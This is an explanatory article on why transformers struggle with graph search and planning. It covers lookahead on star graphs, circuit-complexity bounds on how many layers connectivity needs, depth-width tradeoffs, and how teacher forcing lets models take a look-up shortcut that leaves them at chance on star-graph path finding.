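# Limits of transformer search and planning on graph problems

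## Graph search problems and how a transformer computes

Graph search is the task of finding a route through a network of points and connections. Standard algorithms solve the basic version quickly, in time proportional to the size of the network. AI researchers have returned to the task to test how well transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, can plan. A system often cannot tell which first step is right until it has explored several steps further, so graph search is about the simplest setting that requires searching before acting. Experimenters can also set exactly how much search each problem needs.

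### Graphs and two ways to search them

A graph consists of vertices (points) and edges (connections between pairs of vertices), and n is the number of vertices. An edge can have a direction, like a one-way street, so 0→4 leads from vertex 0 to vertex 4 but not back. Connectivity, also called reachability, is the question of whether any path leads from one given vertex to another. A shortest path uses the fewest edges or, if edges have weights such as distances, has the least total weight. The diameter of a graph is the largest shortest-path distance between connected vertices.

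Take seven vertices and two arms that both leave vertex 0: 0→1→2→3 and 0→4→5→6. The start is 0 and the goal is 6. The diameter is 3 (it would be 6 if the streets were two-way, because one could then travel from 3 to 6). On a drawing the answer is obvious. A model gets no drawing, only text, typically a shuffled list of edges followed by the question:

5 6, 0 1, 4 5, 2 3, 0 4, 1 2; start 0, goal 6

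The order of the list gives no information about the route. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) also shuffle the vertex numbers in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, so that a low number does not indicate a vertex near the start.

Breadth-first search (BFS) explores all vertices one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on. On the example, it finds 1 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 6, and stops after three rounds. Depth-first search (DFS) follows one branch to its end and then backs up. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026), the search moves to the first (lowest-numbered) unvisited child of the current vertex, or returns to the parent if there is none. This produces the walk 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, 4, 5, 6, which takes nine moves to reach a goal three steps away. BFS needs few rounds but does more work in each than DFS does in a move. This matters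 because a transformer is good at doing many things at once but limited in how many it can do in a row.

### Lookahead and the star graph

The distance to the goal is a poor measure of how hard the first move is. In a single chain of a thousand vertices the goal may be very far off, but there is only one way to go. Saparov and colleagues therefore measure lookahead, written L: the number of steps a searcher must explore from the start before it can know which first move is right. Let P be the path from start to goal, and let the Sᵢ be the paths from the start that otherwise share nothing with P. Then, counting lengths in edges,

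L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

The search ends when it either reaches the goal, which takes |P| steps, or exhausts every wrong branch, which takes as many steps as the longest of them. L is the smaller of these two numbers. In the example, both arms have length 3, so L = min(3, 3) = 3. The search sees 1 and 4 at the first step and 2 and 5 at the second, which isn't enough to tell which arm leads to the goal. It reaches 6, at the end of the arm that begins with 4, at the third step.

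A chain has no Sᵢ at all, so the bare formula has nothing to take a maximum over. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, fill the gap with a procedure: run BFS and stop as soon as the goal appears or every surviving path goes through the same child of the start. On a chain this happens in the first round, so L = 1 at any length. (The two definitions can differ by one. Cut the wrong arm of the example down to the single edge 0→1 and the formula gives 1, whereas the procedure gives 2, since it needs another round to find that nothing follows vertex 1.)

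The example is a small star graph, in which several separate chains of equal length leave one start vertex and the goal lies at the end of one of them. With b arms, a model that picks its first move at random is right one time in b. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, use stars because, with equal arms, nothing about the start's neighbours distinguishes the right one. They leave out arms of length two, where a single look-up finds the answer, the vertex with an edge into the goal. Longer arms need a sequence of look-ups even when searching backwards from the goal, 6 to 5 to 4 to 0, although that search never involves a choice. A star is also the smallest graph with exactly one decision point, and *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) treats larger graphs with junctions as stars joined together.

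Random graphs are too easy to be a good test of search. The standard method for generating them, named after Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi, takes n vertices and draws each possible edge independently with the same probability p. Shortcuts are so common that paths stay short, with an average length of roughly (ln n − 0.577)/ln(pn) + ½. Rameshkumar and colleagues applied this formula to the hard portion of NLGraph, a benchmark of graph questions for language models, where n is at least 26 and p at least 0.3. They got an average of about 1.8 steps, and lookahead cannot exceed path length. Saparov and colleagues sampled ten million graphs of 41 vertices from a sparser variant without cycles. Most had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and values above 6 were extremely unlikely. A high score on such graphs is therefore weak evidence of search, and testing deeper search requires graphs designed for that purpose.

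### Path finding as proof search

Path finding applies to logical proofs as well as maps. A rule of the form "if A then B" is a directed edge from A to B, so choosing the next step of a proof is the same problem as choosing the next vertex. Saparov and colleagues give an example in which the task is to prove that Alice can shiver, given that she is a mammal. The rules are that if Alice is a mammal, she is warm-blooded; if she is warm-blooded, she can shiver; if she is a mammal, she has fur; if she has fur, she sheds; and if she is a bird, she is warm-blooded. Two rules apply at the start, and one of them leads through fur to shedding, which is a dead end. The right next step is "Alice is warm-blooded", and the lookahead is 2.

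Rameshkumar and colleagues generate such proofs automatically from graphs, using invented two-syllable words in place of "mammal" and "fur" so that general knowledge doesn't help. The equivalence covers only rules with a single premise. A rule that needs two facts is not an edge between two vertices, and most real proofs contain such rules. A system that cannot handle single-premise rules is therefore unlikely to handle richer logic, but success on them does not guarantee that it can.

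### What happens inside a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words in ordinary text and usually single vertex numbers in these experiments. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that must also reflect the token's position, since otherwise "0 4" and "4 0" would look alike. The vectors then pass through a stack of d layers. Each layer contains attention, a feed-forward module, normalization and shortcut connections, according to Raschka's 2026 explainer on transformer designs. The feed-forward module processes each position separately. Attention is the part that moves information between positions.

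For attention, each position computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v from its current contents, using weights learned in training. It then receives a weighted average of the values at all positions j:

output = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)

The exponent in the attention weights usually includes a scaling factor. If one key matches the query much better than the rest, almost all the weight goes to that key and attention works as a look-up. Suppose the vector for the edge 4→5 contains a query that matches edges beginning with 5. The key of 5→6 matches, so attention copies its value into the vector for 4→5, which then also contains the information that 6 is one step further on.

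Most language models use a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In the list above, 4→5 comes after 5→6, so it can attend to that edge. But 0→1 comes before 1→2, which is at the end of the list, so a later position has to connect the two. Because the edges come in random order, Saparov and colleagues removed the mask in their main experiments and let every token attend to every other.

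The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary from the last position. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token. Training by next-token prediction adjusts the weights over many examples to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. This training can fail badly on star graphs, for reasons discussed in a separate section.

Search is limited because each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A transformer with d layers performs d sequential rounds of attention and then must output a token, however long the edge list is. Each round does a large amount of work in parallel, and it can extend a path by more than one edge, since a layer can join two stretches of path that earlier layers have assembled. Establishing the exact number of layers that connectivity needs requires a proof.

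Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, use a finer count, bounding the longest chain of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers, within one forward pass. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from 4,490 for the smallest they analysed to 11,662 for the largest. Most of these operations add up long lists of numbers inside each layer, which leaves much less room for search than the totals suggest. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, computed a similar measure across open models and found that it mostly tracks the number of layers and has grown slowly over time.

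Some newer designs loosen the limit. A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same layers more than once. Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice, for a fixed total of 44 in succession. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses loops too, and the company's chief scientist has said the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Designs that repeatedly feed internal vectors back into the model, without producing text in between, would be a much larger departure.

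An ordinary transformer can take more consecutive steps by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that it produces before its answer and can read back. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next forward pass, which starts again at the bottom layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this is the only way for information from later layers to get back to earlier ones. On the example graph, a model could work back from the goal with one look-up per token, writing "5", then "4", and then the answer. With T intermediate tokens, the number of consecutive rounds rises from d to as many as (T + 1)·d, and with enough tokens a transformer can in principle simulate any computation. Latent planning is search within a single forward pass, without a chain of thought.

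All of this assumes that the graph is in the prompt. If every prompt contains a new random graph, memorized routes are useless and the weights have to encode a general procedure. In other experiments, the graph stays the same, the model sees many routes through it during training, and the prompt gives only a start and a goal. The weights then have to store the edges too, and the model may produce a correct answer with little search, by recalling a route or combining parts of routes it remembers. Results from one setting don't necessarily apply to the other.

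### Three questions about ability

Whether transformers can search is really three questions, which often have different answers: whether weights exist that solve the task, whether training produces such weights, and whether the trained model still works on problems larger than those in the training data.

Theorists mostly study expressivity, which is whether any weights exist that let a transformer solve a problem. Training may not produce those weights. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) gives the example of parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Researchers have written down transformer weights that compute parity, but training has succeeded only with carefully staged lessons. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on the parity of eight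 bits with 65,536 examples. Accuracy on the training examples stayed between 49.7% and 59.1%, even though only 256 such strings exist.

In the same experiments, a four-layer transformer failed to learn graph reachability even with eight vertices, the smallest size tried. Theories that predict difficulty on this task concern graphs that grow without limit, so they cannot explain a failure at eight vertices. The small transformers also failed to learn the simpler task of deciding whether a given edge appears in a list. They could learn it when the training signal covered every edge instead of just the final answer, so the obstacle in that task was the training.

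A transformer can learn a task well in training and still fail at length generalization, which means succeeding on larger problems. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained a one-layer model to return the bit at a stated position in a string. It learned this for strings of up to 51 bits, but at ten times that length its accuracy was about 60%, where guessing gives 50%. They trace the failure to the attention scores, where a slight error in the weights is multiplied by the square of the position and so becomes large enough to ruin the look-up in long strings. A modified model that kept this error from growing reached 85%.

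A failed training run therefore does not show that no solution exists, and training may not reach a solution even when working weights can be constructed on paper. Xu and colleagues use this distinction to explain why one group reported complete failure at path finding while another reported near-perfect search over many steps. The successful models had trained on a mixture of shallow and deep problems and could extend a simple strategy step by step, whereas the others had to discover the whole strategy at once.

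## How many layers graph connectivity needs

Theorists know fairly precisely how many layers a transformer needs for some setting of its weights to solve graph connectivity. A fixed number of layers is probably not enough for graphs of every size. But the required depth grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of the number of vertices, and in one explicit construction a graph twice as large takes only two more layers. The construction is fully proved, but the impossibility results rest on conjectures.

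### Fixed depth and the class TC⁰

Theorists often study the limits of transformers by translating them into circuits. A circuit takes a fixed number of bits and passes them through logic gates that feed into one another without loops. Its size is the number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which is the number of steps that must run in sequence. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, a circuit may contain threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. For example, a gate that tests for "at most three" outputs 0 on 110011, because the string has four 1s.

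TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve in constant depth and polynomial size. Each input length needs its own circuit, so solving a problem takes a family of them. The number of gates may grow as a fixed power of the input length, such as its cube, but the depth must stay the same. The circuits must also be uniform, meaning that a simple program can print the circuit for any given length. Without uniformity, a designer could build the answers to undecidable problems into the circuits.

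Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth falls inside TC⁰ if its numbers have about log N bits, where N is the number of input tokens. With that many bits, a vector can point to any position in the input but cannot hold a copy of the whole input. The proof builds a circuit that imitates the transformer one layer at a time:

1. A vector with c·log₂ N bits has only N^c possible values. A circuit can therefore compute any function of it by table look-up, with one gate per possible value, in depth 3.
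2. Tables of this kind compute the attention scores for all pairs of positions simultaneously, and a threshold circuit adds up the N scores for each position. Adding N short numbers takes some constant depth a.
3. More tables weight the values by their scores, another addition sums them, and a last set of tables applies the feed-forward module.

Each layer of the transformer thus requires three tables and two additions, or 9 + 2a levels of gates. The input vectors add another 3 levels, so the whole circuit has depth 3 + (9 + 2a)·d. This depth does not depend on N, so a longer input makes the circuit larger but not deeper.

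Padding the input with blank tokens gives the model more positions to compute in, but it does not lift the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many padding tokens solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that this barely depends on the type of attention or the width (the length of the vectors). But if the precision stays at a constant number of bits as inputs grow, the class shrinks to AC⁰, which has no threshold gates and cannot compute a majority vote. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, showed that sampling polynomially many answers and taking a vote doesn't lift the limit either when the chains of thought have constant length. The vote is itself a threshold computation,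 so the combined system stays inside TC⁰.

### Why connectivity seems to lie outside it

The argument against fixed depth uses two complexity classes defined by memory. The class L (for logarithmic space) contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to store only a few pointers into the input. NL allows the same amount of memory, but the machine may also guess, and it succeeds if at least one sequence of guesses does. Such a machine can decide connectivity in a directed graph by remembering the current vertex and guessing the next edge until it reaches the goal.

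Undirected connectivity is complete for L, and directed connectivity is complete for NL, which means that a very simple translation turns any problem in the class into a connectivity question. A fixed-depth transformer that decided undirected connectivity on all graphs would therefore put all of L inside TC⁰. Complexity theorists conjecture that L is not contained in TC⁰, and if they are right, no such transformer exists. For directed graphs, the same argument needs only that NL is not contained in TC⁰. This is a weaker conjecture because NL contains L, so the impossibility is slightly more secure for directed graphs than for undirected ones.

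Neither conjecture had been proved when these papers appeared, and Mirtaheri and colleagues still listed the one about L as an assumption in 2025. In October 2026, OpenAI said its models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 30-year-old assumption about how long hard logic problems take to solve. Independent researchers were still examining the result at the time, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). That hypothesis does not directly affect L and TC⁰, but even well-established assumptions in this field may be false, which is a reason to keep conditional results separate from unconditional ones.

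Even if the conjecture holds, Merrill and Sabharwal's limits are asymptotic, as they point out in the 2022 paper. The limits apply only to large enough inputs, so a transformer may well solve the same problem on small ones. For a model with 40 or 80 layers, the practical question is how large a graph it could handle.

### Doubling the reach in every round

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, answer this with a construction that works on directed and undirected graphs alike. It extends all known paths at once by joining them end to end. Let B_ℓ(i, j) be true if some path of at most 2^ℓ edges leads from vertex i to vertex j. At the start, B₀(i, j) is true if there is an edge from i to j or if i and j are the same vertex. Every round then does two things:

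- For all triples of vertices, it computes C(i, k, j), which is true if B_ℓ(i, k) and B_ℓ(k, j) are both true. Vertex k is then a stopover between i and j.
- It sets B_{ℓ+1}(i, j) to true if C(i, k, j) is true for at least one k.

A path of at most 2^(ℓ+1) edges always has a midpoint that splits it into two paths of at most 2^ℓ edges each, so the round finds every pair of vertices joined by such a path. Counting every vertex as connected to itself preserves the connections made by shorter paths and also covers lengths that are not powers of two, such as three.

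The table below shows the rounds on a chain of eight edges, 0→1→2→…→8. The last column counts the pairs of different vertices for which the model has found a path.

| Round | Longest known path | How it arises | Known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 edge | 0→1 is in the input | 8 |
| 1 | 2 edges | 0→1 and 1→2 join at vertex 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 4 edges | 0 to 2 and 2 to 4 join at vertex 2 | 26 |
| 3 | 8 edges | 0 to 4 and 4 to 8 join at vertex 4 | 36 |

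BFS from vertex 0 would take eight rounds on this chain because it moves its frontier forward one edge at a time. Doubling takes three rounds, but it does work that BFS never does, such as finding the path from 5 to 7, which is irrelevant to the question. This extra work doesn't add rounds for a transformer, because it does all the joins of one round in parallel.

The transformer has a token for every pair (i, j) and every triple (i, k, j). The input starts with the n² entries of the adjacency matrix, a table with a 1 in row i and column j if there is an edge from i to j. Next are n³ padding tokens, one for each triple, followed by the start s and the goal t, encoded as s copies of one symbol and t copies of another. In the first 16 layers, each token uses integer division to compute which pair or triple it represents. Layer 17 sets up B₀. Each round then takes two layers. In the first, the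 token for (i, k, j) looks up the tokens for (i, k) and (k, j) and stores whether both paths exist. In the second, the token for (i, j) averages over all its triples, and any result above zero means there is a path. One final layer looks up the entry for the start and the goal.

With ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, which cover the longest path that n vertices allow, this adds up to 17 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 layers. A transformer of depth d can therefore decide connectivity on n vertices if

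18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ ≤ d

Rounding a logarithm up adds less than 1 to it, so the condition certainly holds if

n ≤ 2^((d − 20)/2)

This formula gives 40 layers as sufficient for 1,024 vertices, slightly more than the 38 required by the exact condition, which allows 2,048 vertices at 40 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal use the exact condition to get 128 vertices for 32 layers, the depth of the small language model OLMo 7B, and about 2.1 billion for the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B. For small graphs, most of the layers do bookkeeping. The seven-vertex example with two arms would take 24 layers, and only six of them do any joining.

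These numbers concern only depth, and the rest of the construction is far from how language models work. A graph with 1,024 vertices needs n³ padding tokens, which is more than a billion. The construction also uses idealized attention, which splits all the weight equally among the tokens with the highest score. Ordinary attention can approximate this at any one input length, but the approximation breaks down on longer inputs. Finally, some attention heads, the parallel units within a layer, must use a causal mask, while others must see the whole input because the pair tokens have to read from triple tokens that come after them.

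Language models usually have only causal attention heads. Merrill and Sabharwal show in the padding paper that a causal model can still imitate an unmasked one if it has roughly one extra copy of the input per layer as padding, so that each copy can read the one before it.

The two joining layers have the same weights in every round, so a looped transformer can run one fixed set of weights on graphs of any size if it repeats the pair ⌈log₂ n⌉ times. The padding paper generalizes this: with padding and a number of loops proportional to log N, transformers solve exactly the problems in TC¹, the class of threshold circuits whose depth may grow as the logarithm of the input. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding as workspace and looping as sequential depth, and no polynomial amount of workspace makes up for missing depth. A model like Nanbeige4.2-3B, which always loops twice, does not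 get this benefit as graphs grow, because its total depth is fixed.

### Whether fewer layers could do

The TC⁰ argument rules out constant depth, but not a method whose depth grows much more slowly than the logarithm. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, give evidence against such a method by comparing transformers to massively parallel computation, a model of data centres in which many machines each hold a small part of the input. In each round, every machine can do any computation on what is in its memory, then exchange messages with the others, sending and receiving no more than its memory can hold. An algorithm's efficiency is measured only by the number of rounds it takes.

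A layer of attention is like a round of messages between machines running in parallel. Sanford and colleagues show that a transformer with R + 1 layers can carry out any R-round procedure if each machine's memory is small enough. Fast procedures for connectivity already existed, so a transformer can find the connected parts of an undirected graph with depth proportional to log D, where D is the largest diameter of any part. Even a huge graph needs few layers if its distances are short. This construction reads a plain list of edges and uses no padding, so it seems closer to practice than the one with n³ blank tokens. However, its width has to grow as a small power of the input length, and it assumes the feed-forward modules can compute any function of a single token's vector, however complex.

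The lower bound uses the reverse simulation, in which parallel machines imitate a transformer layer by layer. This takes one machine for each token, one for each pair of tokens, and a constant number of rounds per layer. If parallel machines cannot solve a problem in few rounds, then shallow transformers of limited width cannot solve it either. The hard problem used here is distinguishing a single cycle through all the vertices from two separate cycles of half the length. Every vertex has exactly two neighbours in both cases, so the two graphs look the same near any vertex. According to the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, distinguishing them takes a number of rounds proportional to log n, as long as no machine can hold nearly the whole graph. If so, the depth needed for connectivity must grow as log D on graphs with long distances, which makes logarithmic depth necessary as well as sufficient.

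No proof of the conjecture is in sight. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explains that showing even one polynomial-time problem needs more than a constant number of rounds would separate P, the class of all polynomial-time problems, from NC¹, the class of problems solvable by very shallow circuits. Whether those classes differ is a famous open question. Transformers and this kind of parallel computation also correspond only loosely. Imitating a transformer takes about N² machines, but the result in the other direction covers only procedures that use about N. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) notes that transformers might therefore be strictly more powerful.

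The two lower bounds complement each other. The TC⁰ argument allows any polynomial width but assumes simple feed-forward modules, while the cycle argument allows arbitrarily powerful feed-forward modules but assumes vectors much smaller than the graph. Under that assumption, the cycle argument shows that connectivity needs at least logarithmic depth, whereas the TC⁰ argument only rules out constant depth.

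Graph neural networks do far worse at this task, although they were designed for graphs. Each vertex has a vector and exchanges messages only with its neighbours, so information travels one edge per layer. Sanford and colleagues restate an earlier result, which doesn't rely on a conjecture, that deciding connectivity requires the depth times the square root of the width to be at least about N^(1/4), where N is the number of edges. At a fixed width, a graph with sixteen times as many edges needs about twice the depth. A transformer needs only a constant number of extra layers for the same growth, because attention can connect any two positions directly, regardless of the graph's shape.

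### Easier and harder graph tasks

Connectivity is intermediate in difficulty among graph problems. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (Sanford, Fatemi et al., 2024) groups common graph tasks by the transformer that suffices to solve them. N now stands for the total number of vertices and edges.

| Group | Examples | Sufficient size |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Counting vertices or edges; checking whether an edge exists; number of edges at a vertex | One layer, width about log N |
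| Parallelizable | Undirected connectivity; checking for cycles; minimum spanning forest | About log N layers, width a small power of N, in some cases with padding |
| Search | Shortest path; diameter; directed reachability | About log N layers, width slightly above √N |

Retrieval tasks take a single look-up or count. Parallelizable tasks are those equivalent to undirected connectivity, meaning that a solution to one can be turned into a solution to another by adding a constant number of layers. If the cycle conjecture holds, parallelizable tasks need at least logarithmic depth at small width, even with polynomial padding. The paper's search tasks are those equivalent to shortest path in the same sense. Even without the conjecture, a single layer can decide connectivity, find shortest paths or detect cycles only if its width times its number of heads is roughly as large as the graph.

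The paper left it unknown whether narrow models of logarithmic depth could also solve search tasks, given enough padding. The doubling construction seems to settle this for directed reachability, since it handles directed graphs at a fixed width by using more padding. The two formal models differ in details such as the input format, but the exact match with TC¹ suggests that these details matter little. Parallelizable and search tasks would then need about the same depth but different amounts of space.

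The same paper also reports results for models trained on connectivity questions from GraphQA, a benchmark of graph problems. A transformer with 60 million parameters got 92.9% right after 1,000 training examples and 98.0% after 100,000. The graph neural network that did best with 1,000 examples got 94.0%, and only 94.4% with more data. In a related blog post, Sanford and Fatemi (2024) attribute this to a difference between capacity and learnability. They say graph neural networks start out biased towards good solutions, so they learn from few examples, but are limited in what they can represent. This explanation fits the theorems, but the accuracy figures don't show which procedure the transformer uses, and a crude one would also score well on a benchmark of mostly easy graphs.

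### Trading depth for width

The cycle argument fails when a single vector is large enough to hold the graph. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, using one input token per vertex that contains the vertex's row of the adjacency matrix. With width proportional to n, two layers are enough to tell one cycle from two. Both graphs have only n edges, so attention can collect all the edges in one vector, and the feed-forward module can then determine whether they form one cycle or two. Yehudai and colleagues take this as a sign that such lower bounds are brittle, since a slight increase in width overturns them.

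A general graph can have around n² edges, too many for a vector of that size. A random compression can shrink each row to a short summary. Together, the summaries contain about n·log³ n numbers and still determine with high probability whether the graph is connected. One vector of that width can hold them all, and a constant number of layers is again enough.

This is compatible with the TC⁰ result, by which no polynomial width is enough for a model of fixed depth to solve connectivity, because Yehudai and colleagues let the feed-forward module compute any function of the vector it receives. In this construction, the module runs an entire connectivity algorithm, and the layer count does not include its sequential steps. With the shallow feed-forward modules of real transformers, the whole model would be in TC⁰, and the construction would fail on large graphs if the conjecture about L is true.

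Extra depth also cannot always make up for small width. In the same input format, finding two vertices with edges in both directions between them requires width × precision × heads × depth to be at least proportional to n, and this bound is unconditional. With narrow vectors, depth must therefore grow as a power of n instead of a logarithm. The bound arises because a narrow vector cannot hold a row of n entries, so the result depends on feeding in whole rows.

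On graphs of moderate size, width seems to substitute fairly well for depth in practice. Yehudai and colleagues trained transformers with about 100,000 parameters each, ranging from one layer of width 125 to ten layers of width 40, to decide whether graphs of 50 or 100 vertices are connected. All were about equally accurate, but the shallow models ran much faster because hardware can parallelize the work within a layer but must run the layers in order. The one-layer model's width exceeded the number of vertices, so its success doesn't conflict with any of the lower bounds. The graphs were synthetic, and nothing indicates that they included hard cases like the pair of cycles.

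### From existing weights to learned ones

All of these constructions use weights chosen by hand rather than learned in training. The best evidence that training can produce something similar comes from tasks without branching.

Sanford and colleagues, in the paper on parallel computation, trained small transformers on a task of repeated look-ups. Given a string of letters, the model finds the previous occurrence of the last letter and reads the letter after it, then repeats this from the letter it just read, for k look-ups in all. In "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, and the b before that one is followed by c, so the answer for k = 2 is c. In theory, ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers are enough. The trained models matched this closely, with four layers handling up to 4 look-ups, five layers up to 8 and six layers up to 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the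 intermediate steps of the hand-made solution, so the models had apparently learned to double the number of look-ups covered with each added layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal also ran their experiments on a different task, tracking a running product of permutations of five objects. They trained models on 100 million sequences and measured the maximum length at which a model stayed at least 95% accurate. As predicted, adding layers extended this length more effectively than adding width. Doubling the length took about 4.8 more layers, compared with 4 in the theory for ordinary transformers. Doubling the width of a six-layer model extended the length by only about seven steps.

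Both tasks have a single path to follow, like a chain in a graph. When graphs branch, and a model can often judge them correctly without tracing any path, training can lower the error in easier ways than by learning the real algorithm. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) shows that whether a model learns that algorithm depends on its training data, especially on how the distances in the graphs compare with the model's reach, which is exactly 3^d for the simplified transformer in that work.

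The lower bounds are just as hard to apply to a given model. They concern the worst case as n grows. If the conjectures hold, a model of any fixed depth errs on some graphs, but the theorems do not specify how large or how rare those graphs are. A model could fail on long cycles and still be right about nearly every graph it is given. The theorems also leave out the constants, so "proportional to log n" could mean 3 layers or 300 for a graph with a thousand vertices. A four-layer transformer failed to learn reachability on eight vertices. The doubling construction would take 24 layers for a graph of that size, but none of these theorems rules out a four-layer solution.

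## Why next-token training fails on a star-shaped graph

After training on 200,000 star graphs with two arms and nine vertices, GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer language model, found the right path in 48.9% of new graphs, no better than chance. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) attributes this failure to the way language models learn, and it began a debate about whether next-token prediction can teach a model to plan. Researchers have since trained ordinary transformers to solve the task, so the failure seems to come mostly from the training signal rather than the architecture.

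### How teacher forcing gives the path away

When a model generates text, it reads back its own earlier tokens. During training it usually reads the correct earlier tokens instead, whatever it would have written itself. This method, known as teacher forcing, lets a transformer learn from every position of an example in parallel. For a prompt p with the correct answer r₁, r₂, …, training maximizes

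Σᵢ log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁)

so the model always sees the correct answer up to the token it has to predict.

In the example star with the arms 0→1→2→3 and 0→4→5→6 and the goal 6, the correct answer is "0 4 5 6". The opening 0 is just a copy of the start. The other three vertices differ greatly in difficulty:

| Vertex to predict | Answer so far | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Find out which arm leads to 6 |
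| 5 | 0 4 | Look up the edge that begins with 4 |
| 6 | 0 4 5 | Look up the edge that begins with 5, or copy the goal |

Only the 4 requires search. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the look-up in the other two rows the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Two layers of attention are enough for this look-up, so a model learns it quickly. After that, the later vertices cause almost no error, so they barely change the weights any further. More training data doesn't help, because the cheat works on every example.

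The lost vertices would have helped the model learn the easy solution, which is to work backwards through the answer, finding that 5 comes before 6 and 4 comes before 5. Once the model predicts those vertices with the cheat, it has to learn the whole chain of look-ups from the first vertex alone, where the training signal only reflects whether the end result was right. If each of L steps could be any of c operations, there are c^L combinations to try. With ten operations and four steps, there are 10,000 combinations, and one with three correct steps scores no better than one with none correct.

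This argument makes the failure plausible but doesn't prove it, so the case depends on experiments. Bachmann and Nagarajan concede that every step on a star is the same look-up, so a model biased toward repeating one operation would have only c candidates to try.

### What the trained models did

Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 training graphs for each shape, with shuffled edges and vertex numbers drawn from a pool of 100. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so unfamiliar sizes can't explain the errors. They trained GPT-2 Large, which had already been pretrained on ordinary text. They also trained two models from scratch, a 12-layer transformer called GPT-Mini and a recurrent model without attention called Mamba.

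The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large in percent. The last two columns show its accuracy with remedies explained below, in the section on changed training objectives.

| Arms (b) | Lookahead (L) | Chance (1/b) | Standard training | Follows a given arm | Trained on first vertex only | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.8 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
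| 2 | 19 | 50 | 49.2 | 99.7 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 19.4 | 100 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

In nearly every case, standard accuracy fell to 1/b, where b is the number of arms. On five short arms, GPT-Mini scored 19.1% and Mamba 20.2%, so the failure isn't peculiar to attention. With twenty arms, the models struggled to fit even the training data. In the other cases they fitted their training graphs perfectly, but they must have memorized the first vertex of each one, since they had no rule that worked on new graphs.

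To test for the cheat, the experimenters gave the model a random neighbour of the start as if it were correct. The model then followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not the goal was there. They also removed all later vertices from training, which left only the hard choice of the first vertex, and accuracy stayed at chance. Under teacher forcing, the later vertices therefore neither help nor hinder the model in learning the first one.

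### Errors in generation and failure in training

An older criticism of next-token prediction is that small errors add up as a model generates. If each token is wrong with probability ε, an answer of T tokens is entirely correct with probability (1 − ε)^T. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of at least one mistake in 200 tokens is about 87%.

On star-shaped graphs, the failure occurs at the first step rather than through errors that compound along the path. When GPT-Mini was given the correct first vertex, it completed the path almost perfectly, even on arms of length 39.

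Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim about training is the stronger of the two because it challenges the assumption, on which the compounding argument rests, that the model has learned the task. If a model is 99% accurate at each token, a program that checks its output and backtracks could correct occasional errors. A model trained on stars has learned nothing about which arm leads to the goal, so they conclude that no such program could extract a plan from it. That conclusion is slightly too strong for a single star, where a program could find the goal by sampling about b paths. But then the program is doing the search, and with k such junctions in a row it would need about b^k attempts.

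### Changing what the model has to predict

The simplest remedy is to reverse the path, so that the model writes 6, 5, 4, 0. The model can then find each vertex with one look-up, and GPT-2 Large exceeds 99% on all five shapes. This works because the model writes out the search as it goes, much like a chain of thought. However, someone must know in advance that the problem is easy to solve backwards, which is rarely obvious outside of puzzles.

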